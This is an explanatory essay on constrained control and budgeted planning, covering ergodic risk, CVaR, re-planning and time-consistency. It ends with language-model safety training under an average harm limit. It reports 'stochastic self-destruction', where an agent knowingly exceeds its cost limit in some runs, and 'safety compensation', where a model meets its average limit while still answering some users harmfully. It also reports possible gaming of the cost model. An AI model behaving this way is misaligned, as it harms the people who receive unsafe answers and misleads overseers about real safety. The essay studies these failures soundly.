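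They rely instead on a strong form of ergodicity, in which the influence of the starting state fades at a geometric rate. Talebi and Li (2024), in *Ergodic-Risk Criterion for Stochastically Stabilizing Policy Optimization*, prove it by showing that large states shrink on average. In the example, the expected fourth power of the next state is

x⁴/16 + 1.5x² + E[w⁴].

From a state of 10, whose fourth power is 10,000, this comes to 778 with Gaussian noise and 875 with shocks. Because of the last term, the noise needs a finite fourth moment, E[w⁴]. Otherwise the expected fourth power would be infinite from every state, and so would the variance of the squared cost. If the cost were linear in the state, the noise would need only a finite variance.

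The other conditions are more restrictive. The system must be linear, and its noise must be independent from step to step, with the same distribution and a mean of zero at every step. The noise and the system's dynamics together must be able to move the state in every direction. The controller must be *stabilising*, meaning that the state would shrink to zero without noise. Software that answers email or writes code is not a linear system, so its designer could measure surprises in the same way but could not assume that the normal limit holds.

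### What a controller can change

With several state variables, let Q be the matrix of cost weights, N the covariance of the noise as it enters the state, and Σ the long-run covariance of the state. Talebi and Li's formula is then

conditional variance = 4 tr[Q N Q (Σ − N)] + m₄,

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and m₄ is the variance of the cost that one step's noise would cause on its own. The difference Σ − N is the part of the state's covariance left over from earlier noise.

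A controller can reduce this leftover part by correcting deviations faster, but it cannot change m₄ as long as the cost depends only on the state. In the scalar example, the leftover part contributes 1.33 to the conditional variance under either kind of noise. Removing it would cut that variance by 40% under Gaussian noise, from 3.3 to 2, but by only about 1% under shocks, from 100.3 to 99. No linear controller could meet a limit of 80 under shocks, so a designer who set that limit would have to shield the machine from the shocks or change how it responds to them.

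When the noise is skewed, the controller can also add a constant push, which keeps the state away from its target on average. The 2024 paper covers such controllers too, and its formula for them gains a term for the skewness of the noise. *Risk-Constrained Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect with a robot flying along a line. Suppose a gust moves the robot by 10 with probability 1/10 at each step, always in the same direction, and the cost is the squared distance from the target. The controller chooses where the robot will be if no gust comes.

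| Position without a gust | Cost without a gust | Cost with a gust | Average cost | Variance of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 81 | 9 | 576 |
| −3 | 9 | 49 | 13 | 144 |
| −5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The position −1 has the lowest average cost. At −5 the robot is equally far from its target with and without a gust, so the surprises disappear, but the average cost is nearly three times as high. A limit on fluctuation does not rule out costs that are high and steady, so the designer still needs to minimise or limit the average cost.

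### The constrained control problem

Talebi and Li minimise the long-run average of a quadratic cost on the state's deviation and the controller's effort, while keeping the conditional variance below a limit. Suppose the next state is x + u + noise, where u is the controller's push, and the cost is x² + 2u². The best linear controller is u = −0.5x, which produces the system in the scalar example and has an average cost of 2. With Gaussian noise, the conditional variance of x² under this controller is 3.33. To meet a limit of 3, the controller has to push harder, with u = −0.553x, which raises the average cost by 0.7% to 2.014.

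For a quadratic cost, this constraint is equivalent to a limit on expected cost. The conditional variance equals 4 times the average of x², minus 4, plus m₄, so a limit of 3 is the same as a limit of 1.25 on the average of x². Under shocks, the same limit of 1.25 corresponds to a conditional variance of 100. Tsiamis and colleagues had already proved an equivalence of this kind for runs of fixed length. The ergodic-risk limit adds a way to set the budget using the fourth moment of the noise, which a designer looking only at average costs would ignore.

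The equivalence also makes the problem easy to solve with a multiplier. Adding λ times the conditional variance to the average cost raises the weight on x² from 1 to 1 + 4λ. Each λ has exactly one best controller, which varies smoothly with λ, and at λ ≈ 0.092 it is u = −0.553x. Finding the right multiplier therefore also gives the right policy, unlike in the queue, where no multiplier singled out the right mix.

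Talebi and Li's primal-dual algorithm uses this property. An inner loop finds the best controller for the current multiplier, which takes very few steps because the problem is an ordinary linear-quadratic one with heavier penalties on the state. The algorithm then applies the usual multiplier update, with step sizes that shrink over time. Reducing the error to ε takes a number of multiplier updates proportional to 1/ε². The algorithm requires the system's equations and the moments of the noise, and Talebi and Li leave learning from samples to future work. Learning m₄ from data would be hard when it depends on shocks that occur in 1% of steps.

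The duality proof assumes that some stabilising controller is strictly within the limit. It also covers only constraints on the cost of the state, without the controller's effort. When effort is included, the full cost x² + 2u² has a conditional variance of 7.5 under the controller u = −0.5x. Under the stronger controller that met the limit on x², the variance is about 7.8, because that controller responds to every deviation with a larger push, which adds more to the cost. An owner who cares about effort as well as deviations could therefore end up with more fluctuation after imposing the limit on x².

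Talebi and Li tested the method on a simulated Grumman X-29, an aircraft that is unstable without active control, using eight state variables and five control inputs. They added a strong gust every 500 steps to noise drawn from a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a finite fourth moment but an infinite fifth one. Methods that average an exponential of the cost cannot handle such noise, because the average is infinite. With the limit set 20% below the conditional variance of the best unconstrained controller, the average cost rose by only about 0.25%, and the aircraft responded less strongly to the gusts in the plotted runs.

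That reduction requires little sacrifice, but two features of the test weaken it as evidence for the theory. The listed settings put a weight on the control inputs in the constrained cost, which the duality proof doesn't cover. The gusts also arrive every 500 steps, whereas the theorem assumes independent noise. Tsiamis and colleagues obtained a similar effect in a simulation of a flying robot with random gusts. Their controller tripled the feedback on the robot's position in the main wind direction, which made large deviations much rarer but required more effort and made average performance somewhat worse.

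Talebi and Li search only deterministic linear controllers in both papers, so they don't test whether randomising would help. Tsiamis and colleagues allow any controller that uses the history, and the optimal controller they find is deterministic. As in other linear-quadratic problems, a random input has a higher expected cost than applying its average. They can also meet the risk limit exactly by adjusting the multiplier, because the risk changes continuously with it. These results don't show whether randomising would help an agent that can only choose between working fast and working carefully.

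### Measuring risk one step at a time

Rojas and Lee (2025) make a different proposal with a similar name in *Ergodic Risk Measures*. They ask how an agent should assess risk if it never stops learning and its surroundings or risk tolerance may change. They require that the agent can compute the risk from a finite memory and that new observations keep affecting the assessment. The risk of the total reward up to a fixed step fails because later observations don't affect it, and moving that step to infinity would require unlimited memory. Rojas and Lee define an ergodic risk measure as one that the agent can compute accurately from a recent stretch of its history, without having to rank future outcomes in the same order forever.

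The researchers' main example is the long-run average of the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of each step's reward, where CVaR is the mean over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. In their simulation, an agent can stay in a "red world", where every reward is close to −0.7, or a "blue world", where rewards are close to −1.0 or −0.2 with equal probability. When the objective averaged the worst 90% of rewards, the agent learned to stay in the blue world, which has the higher mean reward (−0.6 against −0.7). After 50,000 steps, the researchers changed the objective to average the worst 10%, and the agent moved to the red world.

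Rojas and Lee also give a proof that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal for such objectives, under assumptions that make the long-run result independent of the starting state. Their proof treats the risk as a fixed reward for each action in each state. This is doubtful for CVaR, because whether a reward belongs to the worst tenth depends on the other rewards the policy earns. The same proof would apply to an agent that maximises the average of its *best* rewards, but there is a counterexample for that objective.

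*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (Xia, Yu and Glynn, 2023) considers an enterprise whose worst outcomes come from events it can't control, such as pandemics, so its manager concentrates on the better ones. In an example with three states and three actions, the aim is to maximise the average of the best 30% of rewards. The best randomised policy reaches 93.24, compared with 92.67 for the best deterministic policy.

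We can see why from how often the randomised policy earns each reward. It earns 94, the highest reward available, on about 28.7% of steps, which leaves 1.3% of all steps to complete the best 30%. In one state it usually takes an action that earns 39, but with probability 2.55% it takes another that earns 77, which is just often enough to fill the remaining 1.3%. The 30% cutoff acts like a budget that the agent should use up exactly. Xia and colleagues prove that at most one extra action is necessary in unichain problems, by counting equations in a linear programme as for a cost limit. In their other main example, a university endowment that also values its average return, the best policy is deterministic.

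The direction of optimisation explains the difference. The average over the highest outcomes is also concave, so mixing policies can help an agent that maximises it, but not a cautious agent that minimises it because the outcomes are costs. Rojas and Lee's agent is cautious in this sense, because its worst rewards are its highest losses. A deterministic policy is therefore enough for it, although their general proof is too broad. Xia and colleagues likewise note that the need to randomise vanishes when the agent minimises CVaR. This applies when CVaR is the objective, but randomising can still help an agent that maximises something else under a limit on CVaR.

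### Slow faults and permanent losses

A risk measure for single steps does not depend on the order in which costs arrive. In the earlier example of an agent with rare faults that last about 1,000 tasks, each task in the long run costs 4 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. The same is true of the queue agent with fresh draws, so the two agents have the same long-run CVaR for single tasks, although the faulty agent's average cost takes far longer to settle.

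Talebi and Li's definition even ranks these agents in the wrong order. The conditional variance is 3 for the agent with fresh draws and only about 0.008 for the faulty one, because almost every cost during a fault can be predicted from the previous one. A new fault counts as a surprise of about 4, although it will cost about 4,000 before it clears. The variance of the total cost, divided by the number of tasks, is 3 for the agent with fresh draws and about 4,500 for the faulty one.

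The same thing happens in linear systems that recover slowly. In the scalar example with shocks, suppose 90% of the deviation remains after each step instead of 50%. The conditional variance rises by only 16%, to 116, while the variance of the total cost over a long run becomes 18 times as large. An expected-cost limit would detect this change better, since the average cost rises from 1.33 to 5.26. Tsiamis and colleagues warn that forecasting one step ahead can make a controller short-sighted if the designer chooses the cost weights carelessly. A designer who wants to limit variation in the total cost could instead define the surprise as the change in the forecast of total present and future cost. A shock of 10 would then count as about 133 in the original example and about 526 in the slower one.

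The ergodic-risk criterion does not detect permanent losses. Talebi and Li's theorem excludes them because a stabilised linear system always recovers from a shock, but the formula can be applied where the theorem doesn't hold, with no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose the queue agent makes a single random draw at the start that gives it a probability of 1/4 of working fast on every task. The first task brings a surprise of 3 or −1, and every later cost is predictable. That single surprise shrinks to zero when divided by √t, so the agent appears to have no ergodic risk, although a quarter of its runs cost four times the budget forever. The delivery robot on the direct route also scores zero, even if its owner counts a cost of 1 for every trip that a destroyed robot misses. The owner therefore has to check first for states without an exit, and limit the probability of reaching them separately.

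## Keeping to the budget when the agent re-plans

Agents often re-plan during a run, because they learn something new or because planning the whole run at the start takes too long. Without a budget this does no harm, because by Bellman's principle re-planning finds nothing better than the rest of the original plan. A plan with this property is *time-consistent*. A limit on expected cost can make a plan time-inconsistent, because the expectation also covers outcomes that the agent now knows did not happen.

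### Haviv's example

Moshe Haviv gave the standard example in *On constrained Markov decision processes*. Every run starts in a state x. With probability 1/2 it enters a closed set of states where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent makes its only decision. Action a leads to a second closed set, where the run earns 10 per step, and action b leads to a third, where it earns 20 per step but spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

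If the agent chooses b, the expected share is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which exceeds the limit. Action a is within the limit as long as the second set has a share of at most 0.05. If that share is exactly 0.05, the expected share is 0.125, which is the limit, so any chance of choosing b would exceed it. The agent then has to choose a every time, for an average reward of 5 instead of 10.

A run that started at y could choose b, because 0.1 is below 0.125. The right action at y therefore depends on whether the run started there or at x. An agent that started at x gives up half its reward at y to offset the time that other runs spend in bad states.

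Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the plan is still optimal at y, but for a different limit. Half of the runs have a share of 0.2, so the other half may have a share of only 0.05 if the average is to be 0.125. In general, if the plan reaches y with probability p and the limit at the start is d, the *residual limit* at y is

[ d − (1 − p) × (expected cost of the runs that miss y) ] / p.

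Chong and colleagues prove that a plan that meets the usual optimality conditions at the start is also optimal at every state it can reach, given that state's residual limit. The same multiplier applies in all these states, so the agent always gives a unit of cost the same weight.

They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, who objected to the form of the constraint itself. They cite Shapiro's requirement that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. At y, the agent knows it will never enter the first set, yet the bad states in that set are the only reason it is not allowed to choose b.

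### When the residual limit is too loose

In Haviv's example the residual limit is stricter than the original, but it can also be far looser. Chong and colleagues show this with an example called "squander or save". A person wins the lottery with a small probability ε. A loser decides whether to buy a yacht, and a winner decides whether to squander the money. The overall risk of going broke must not exceed 0.3. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, work through the example with these figures:

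| Outcome and choice | Reward | Risk of going broke |
|---|---|---|
| Lose, no yacht | 10 | 0.2 |
| Lose, yacht | 20 | 0.4 |
| Win, save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Win, squander | 50 | 1 |

If the person doesn't buy the yacht after losing, the residual limit after winning is 0.2 + 0.1/ε, which rises as winning becomes less likely. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 1.2, which has no effect because a risk cannot exceed 1. The best deterministic plan is then to squander the winnings and go broke for certain. Its overall risk is only 0.28 because winning is so rare, and its average reward is 14. Chow and Pavone give 12 as the best possible value, which is the average reward for saving in both cases, but by their own figures squandering after a win is within the limit.

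Randomising moves the excess risk to the losers. Buying the yacht adds 10 units of reward for 0.2 of risk, or 50 units of reward per unit of risk, while squandering adds about 21. A person who can randomise does best by saving after a win and buying the yacht with probability 64% after a loss. This earns 17.75 at an overall risk of exactly 0.3. But most losers then run a risk of 0.4 when they could have kept it to 0.2.

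### The rover and the rocky tunnel

In Haviv's example, the agent at y chooses less risk than the limit alone would allow. An agent that chooses more is more worrying in practice. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that can drive through either of two tunnels in a cave. The problem is *partially observable*, meaning that the rover has to estimate the state from noisy readings. Tunnel A brings more reward, but it has rocks with probability 1/2, and driving over rocks costs 10 in wheel damage. The expected cost must not exceed 5.

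The rover's reading of the terrain is right 80% of the time. If the reading indicates rocks, the probability of rocks in tunnel A rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of entering the tunnel rises to 8. Otherwise, the expected cost falls to 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that always drives through tunnel A has an expected cost of 5, which is exactly the limit.

In Ho and colleagues' simplified version, this plan earns 12, while committing to tunnel B at the start earns 10. The optimal plan therefore enters tunnel A even after a reading indicates rocks. The rover has incurred no cost by then and could still take tunnel B at a lower cost. Ho and colleagues call this *stochastic self-destruction*, where in some runs the agent deliberately exceeds its limit to earn more, although it could have stayed within it.

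Ruling out randomised policies doesn't prevent stochastic self-destruction. A randomised policy often behaves this way because it may draw between a plan that exceeds the limit and one that stays below it. But the rover's plan and the plan that squanders the lottery winnings are both deterministic. In these cases, chance readings and lottery draws separate the high-cost runs from the low-cost ones, just as a coin would.

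### Re-planning with a fresh budget

Suppose the rover re-plans after each reading, with a limit of 5 each time. After a reading that indicates rocks, it now turns back and takes tunnel B, even though it set out towards tunnel A only because it expected to drive through it whatever the reading. The rover chooses each plan on the assumption that it will carry it out, then abandons that plan when it recalculates. In Ho and colleagues' tests, the re-planning rover earned 6.12 on average, compared with 12.00 for keeping to the plan. Committing to tunnel B at the start would have earned 10.

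A fresh budget can also let an agent overspend permanently. The queue agent had a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 10 on its expected discounted cost. One optimal plan was to work fast on the first two tasks and probably the third, then carefully after that. If the agent recalculates this plan before every task with a fresh budget of 10, it is always at the first task of a new plan, so it works fast forever, at a discounted cost of 40.

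Another optimal plan put the fast tasks last, after 13 careful ones. An agent that keeps recalculating that plan never reaches the fast tasks, so it earns 60 instead of 70. The stationary policy that works fast with probability 1/4 stays the same when the agent re-plans, because its expected future cost is 10 before every task. So a designer whose agent re-plans has to check which of several equally good plans the solver returns.

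Subtracting what the agent has already spent from the budget prevents this kind of overspending. After one fast task, the remaining budget is (10 − 4)/0.9, or about 6.67, where dividing by 0.9 converts it to its value at the next task. The agent can use the remaining budget to decide when to work fast instead of flipping a coin, as it can with the running total in the undiscounted queue. If it works fast whenever the remaining budget is at least 4, it works fast on tasks 1, 2, 6 and 46, and then at long intervals. It uses up the whole budget and earns the full 70.

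Using the remaining budget doesn't help the rover, however. It has incurred no cost when it gets the reading, so it still has the full original budget. To plan well, it has to account from the start for the limit applying again after the reading.

### Limits at every point of a run

Ho and colleagues therefore build the later limits into the original problem. After every history that the policy can produce, the expected cost so far plus the discounted expected cost still to come must be within the original limit:

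W(h) + γᵗ V(h) ≤ d.

Here h is the history up to step t, W(h) is the expected cost of the steps already taken, given h, and V(h) is the expected future cost. In other words, the expected future cost must never exceed the remaining budget. The rover may no longer enter tunnel A after a reading that indicates rocks, because 8 is more than 5. It plans for this in advance, so it commits to tunnel B and earns 10.

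If at least one policy meets these *recursive constraints*, some deterministic policy is optimal, because low-cost branches can't offset high-cost ones. Once the state includes the remaining budget, Bellman's principle holds again, so the original plan is still optimal when the agent re-plans from any reachable point.

The limit still applies to an average over what the agent doesn't know, so a rover can keep to it and still damage its wheels by entering a tunnel with a 20% chance of rocks. Requiring every run to stay within the limit would be much stricter, and Ho and colleagues consider it too conservative for agents that can't observe the state.

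They tested the approach on several small planning problems. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the remaining budget fell below zero. Both the original plan and the re-planned one come from a near-optimal method for ordinary expected-cost limits. The re-planner recalculates at each step with its remaining budget.

| Problem and limit | Original plan | Re-planning | Recursive constraints |
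|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified rover, 5 | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger, 3 | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| RockSample, small, 1 | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| RockSample, medium, 1 | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| RockSample, large, 1 | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Tunnels, 1 | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

Where rewards are positive, they are 2% to 39% lower with recursive constraints than with the original plan. Part of this loss probably comes from the new algorithm rather than the constraints. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, which no policy could exceed, the algorithm guaranteed a reward of only 14.9 on the medium RockSample problem after five minutes. A standard solver without constraints guaranteed 23.9.

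Discounting leaves a gap in this protection. An unused budget grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step, so the queue agent's budget of 10 grows to about 43.7 after 14 careful tasks. The agent may then work fast on every task forever, at a discounted cost of 40 from that point, without breaking its recursive constraints.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) closes this gap by giving each state its own limit on the expected discounted cost from then on, regardless of what the agent has already spent or saved. With a limit of 10 before every task, the queue agent can no longer save up its budget for a long high-cost stretch. It can still work fast with probability 1/4, which meets the limit every time and earns the full 70. Unlike recursive constraints, these limits apply to the average over the agent's next random choice, so randomising can still help.

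The agent may have to remember how it reached its current state, as an example from Gan and Mandal shows. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and both lead to state 3, where the agent can either do nothing or take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in state 1 and 1 in states 2 and 3. An agent without memory must never take the action, because runs from state 1 would then break that state's limit, so the agent earns nothing. An agent with memory can take the action only when it came from state 2, which gives it an expected reward of γ/2.

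Even here, re-planning from scratch is unsafe. An agent that came from state 1 and considers only the limit of state 3 would take the action and so break the limit that applied in state 1. The agent has to keep its earlier commitment when it re-plans.

Finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard for such problems, but policies with memory are easier to find. Gan and Mandal's algorithm calculates, for each state, which pairs of expected reward and expected cost the agent can achieve within all the limits. It starts with a set that contains all such pairs and repeatedly removes those that no combination of actions and later pairs can produce. The agent then needs to remember only one target pair, which it updates after each step. For a fixed discount factor, the algorithm finds in polynomial time a policy whose expected reward is within any chosen error of the best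 and which exceeds each limit by at most a chosen small amount.

### Carrying the limit in the state

Another approach keeps the original constraint but adds the current limit to the state. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) attributes the loss of consistency under expectation or probability constraints to a state that omits information the controller needs, and restores consistency by using a state that includes it. *Weak Dynamic Programming for Generalized State Constraints* (2011) likewise tracks the limit as a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one. The limit may rise after one event and fall after another, as long as the changes average to zero.

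Chow and Pavone's version lets the agent choose an action and a limit for each possible next state. The immediate cost plus the risk of the new limits must not exceed the current limit. This loses no reward, since the best choice of limits reproduces the original optimum. For the same reason, it doesn't rule out the behaviour Haviv objected to. In squander or save, the agent could set limits of 1.2 after a win and 0.2 after a loss, which average 0.3, and then squander the winnings.

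The method requires a more complicated calculation because the limit is an extra, continuous state variable, but one calculation covers every later starting point. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) applies the method to a dam whose controller has to reach a final target with probability 0.9. In simulation, the resulting rule reached the target with probability 0.896 from the start and 0.902 when restarted at time 3 with the same requirement.

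Chow and Pavone also cover limits on risk, provided that the risk measure is time-consistent. This means that if two futures have the same costs up to a later time, and one looks less risky from every situation the agent could then be in, it must also look less risky now. Variance fails this test. In one of their examples, an agent first incurs a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability and then a further cost of 10. The total is therefore 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit on the variance is below 25, the agent's best plan is to add an unnecessary cost of 10 whenever the first cost was 0, so that the total is always 20. CVaR of the total cost can also fail, by rejecting a plan that it would accept in every state that might follow. Applying a one-step risk measure repeatedly, from the last step back to the first, avoids such reversals.

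A simpler rule fixes how the limit changes instead of optimising it. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, show that subtracting each cost from the budget is enough when everything is predictable, but not when the next state is random. Suppose an agent with a budget of 6 takes a free action and lands, with equal probability, in a state where it can't avoid an expected cost of 8 or in one where it can't avoid an expected cost of 2. If we ignore discounting, subtraction leaves 6 in both states, which is too little in the first. Their rule is

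new limit = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a)) / γ,

where δ is the current limit, V(s′) is the lowest expected cost achievable from the next state and Q(s, a) is the lowest expected cost once the agent has taken action a. The agent may take only actions for which Q(s, a) is at most δ. In the example, Q is 5, so there is 1 unit to spare, and the new limits are 9 and 3. The agent always has a permitted action, and its expected cost stays within the original limit.

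The drawback is that every action must fit its limit separately. In squander or save, the lowest possible overall risk is 0.185, which leaves 0.115 to spare. The limits are therefore 0.165 after a win and 0.315 after a loss, the same numbers that Chow and Pavone calculate for always saving. These limits rule out both squandering and the yacht. The table compares the main options with a 10% chance of winning.

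| Where the limit applies | Best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, coin allowed | Save after a win, yacht with probability 64% after a loss | 17.75 |
| 0.3 after the lottery, coin allowed | Squander with probability 26%, yacht with probability 50% | 17.03 |
| At the start, no coin | Squander after a win, no yacht | 14 |
| After the lottery, to each action separately | Save, no yacht | 12 |

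Applying the limit again after the lottery reduces the reward by 4% if the person may still toss a coin, but applying the limit to each action reduces it by almost a third. The loss can be much smaller when the agent has many small decisions. In Brahmanage and Kumar's grid-world tests, their policy stayed within the limit and earned slightly less than the optimum from linear programming, and the gap closed as the agent's movements became more predictable.

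Language models can read their remaining budget as text. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave two small models a budget of steps, tokens or tool calls and reported the total and remaining amounts at every turn. Even with this information, the models solved only 37% and 19% of coding tasks within a 36-step budget before further training. Training with penalties for overspending made them better at both finishing tasks and staying within budget, including budgets they had not seen in training. They learned to make more tool calls per step when steps were scarce.

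Lamb and colleagues warn that a single constraint pooled over all budgets would let an agent exceed tight budgets and make up for it by underspending on generous ones. Two of their rewards therefore use a separate learned penalty for each budget. A harsher reward, which gave −1 for any overspending, generally produced the best compliance, but the share of tasks solved within budget, averaged across budgets, was 6.0 percentage points lower than with the best method. With a reward that gave nothing for overspending, the share was 3.3 points lower.

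### The case for keeping to the original plan

An owner with many rovers may want stochastic self-destruction. Suppose a hundred rovers draw replacement wheels from one store, which can cover an average cost of 5 per rover, and it doesn't matter which rovers use the wheels. About 50 will get a reading that indicates rocks. If those 50 still drive through tunnel A, the expected total cost is 50 × 8 + 50 × 2 = 500, which the store can cover, and the fleet earns 1,200. With recursive constraints, it earns 1,000.

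In such a fleet, an agent that re-plans on its own can break the shared limit. If every copy in Haviv's example chooses b at y because 0.1 is below the limit of 0.125, the average share of time in bad states rises to 0.15. The residual limit of 0.05 looks arbitrary if you consider only one copy, but it accounts for the time that less lucky copies spend in bad states.

Chong and colleagues take the opposite view of Haviv's example. They argue that limits should cover only the consequences of the agent's decisions, and the agent's choice at y does not affect whether a run enters the first set. They would therefore limit only the second and third sets, which lets the agent choose b and doubles its average reward from 5 to 10. A limit on every run would not help, because runs that enter the first set break it whatever the agent does. Their proposal is reasonable if 0.125 is a standard for the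 agent's own conduct. If it is the most a shared service can handle, the service will be overloaded whether or not the agent is at fault.

The argument for keeping the original plan is weakest when the costs fall on different people. The owner of one rover gains nothing when someone else's rover avoids wheel damage, and a person in one robot's path is no safer if other robots' paths are clear. In these cases the limit should apply again each time the agent learns something important, and the agent should account for this when it first plans.

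An operator who keeps the original plan should record the residual limit at each decision. Otherwise, an auditor who sees a rover enter a tunnel with an expected cost of 8 under a limit of 5 can't tell whether the rover is following its plan or malfunctioning.

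## Language models trained under an average safety limit

A common method of safety training limits only the average harm of a language model's answers over all prompts. A model can meet this limit and still give some people harmful answers, and the harmless answers it gives to others do not help them. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced this approach, and later methods have either adopted the limit or tried to fix it.

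### Helpfulness under a limit on expected harm

Developers often train chat models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, clear instructions for a crime help the person who asked for them, but a refusal is safer.

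Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* C on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

A run here consists of one prompt x and one answer y. The language model picks the answer piece by piece, but R and C score it as a whole. Dai and colleagues' original aim was C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer the model might give. They found this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

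E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

The average covers the training prompts and the answers the model samples, and d sets a margin. Training uses the multiplier updates described earlier. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) uses the same kind of limit, also because it is hard to train a neural network to keep every possible answer within a limit.

Dai and colleagues applied their method in three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers rated 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. From the second round on, they also looked for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training set, so the safety limit may not explain the whole improvement. The method covers only single answers, not longer conversations.

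### Harmless answers that offset harmful ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a weakness of the average limit that they call *safety compensation*. Suppose a model gets two prompts equally often and its answers have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, but the second answer is unsafe. If these were the only two possible costs, up to two thirds of answers could be unsafe without the average exceeding the limit.

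The average is taken over users and prompts, not over time. Someone who keeps sending the second prompt gets an unsafe answer every time, however long they use the model. The same thing happened when each run of the queue agent stayed at one of two sites, and low costs at one site offset costs above the limit at the other. Here, costs can be far below zero, so a model can offset a harmful answer by making a harmless one even more cautious, though the extra caution may help nobody.

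Once the average is within the limit, the multiplier can fall and training can focus on helpfulness. Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on sets of prompts for which its initial average cost was above, near or below the limit. Towards the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with their own method.

That method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), maximises

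E[ R(x, y) − λ max(C(x, y), 0) ].

Every harmless answer now counts as zero, so it cannot offset a harmful one. In the two-prompt example, the average of max(C, 0) is 2.5, and the penalty still pushes the model to make the second answer safer.

In each round, λ grows in proportion to the average of max(C, 0). This average cannot be below zero, so λ never falls, even though it looks like a multiplier. It also means that no policy can be strictly within the limit, so the usual guarantees for multipliers do not apply.

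Peng and colleagues prove that the problem is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe if λ can grow without bound. In practice they cap λ, at 15 for Alpaca-7B. With that cap, an answer with a cost of 0.1 loses at most 1.5 units of reward in the formula above, so it may still score best if it is helpful enough.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B and the smaller Llama 3.2-3B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the Safe RLHF project. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which learns directly from preference rankings for helpfulness and safety, one after the other. For Alpaca-7B, they used the Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other researchers had released.

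| Model and training | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
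| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Alpaca-7B trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost well below the limit of 0, but the cost model still rates 9.4% of its answers unsafe. RePO lowers this share to 3.9% without making the answers less helpful.

The cost model that produced these scores also guided RePO's training, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this model scores favourably. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the first-round cost model misclassified 4.4% of answers, a larger share than it classifies as unsafe after RePO.

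GPT-4o, which was not used in training, also rates RePO safest for both models. But it rates SACPO safer than Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, while the cost model ranks them in the reverse order. The last two columns are not directly comparable, because the cost model scored the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, while GPT-4o judged 100 prompts from that set and 418 from four other safety datasets. RePO's drop from 96.1% to 72.0% may reflect harder prompts as well as a stricter judge.

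### More confidence in the same average

A model may also meet the average limit on its training prompts only by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. The method sets some prompts aside and trains the model under a stricter requirement, that the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation stay within the limit. It then uses the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost, and returns no model if this bound is above the limit.

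If the sample average is normally distributed, the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is then at most a chosen δ. This probability is over the random choice of data and does not limit the share of harmful answers. In the two-prompt example, the standard deviation of the cost is 7.5. With 4,000 reserved prompts and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.15 above the measured average of −2.5, so the model passes easily even though half its answers are unsafe.

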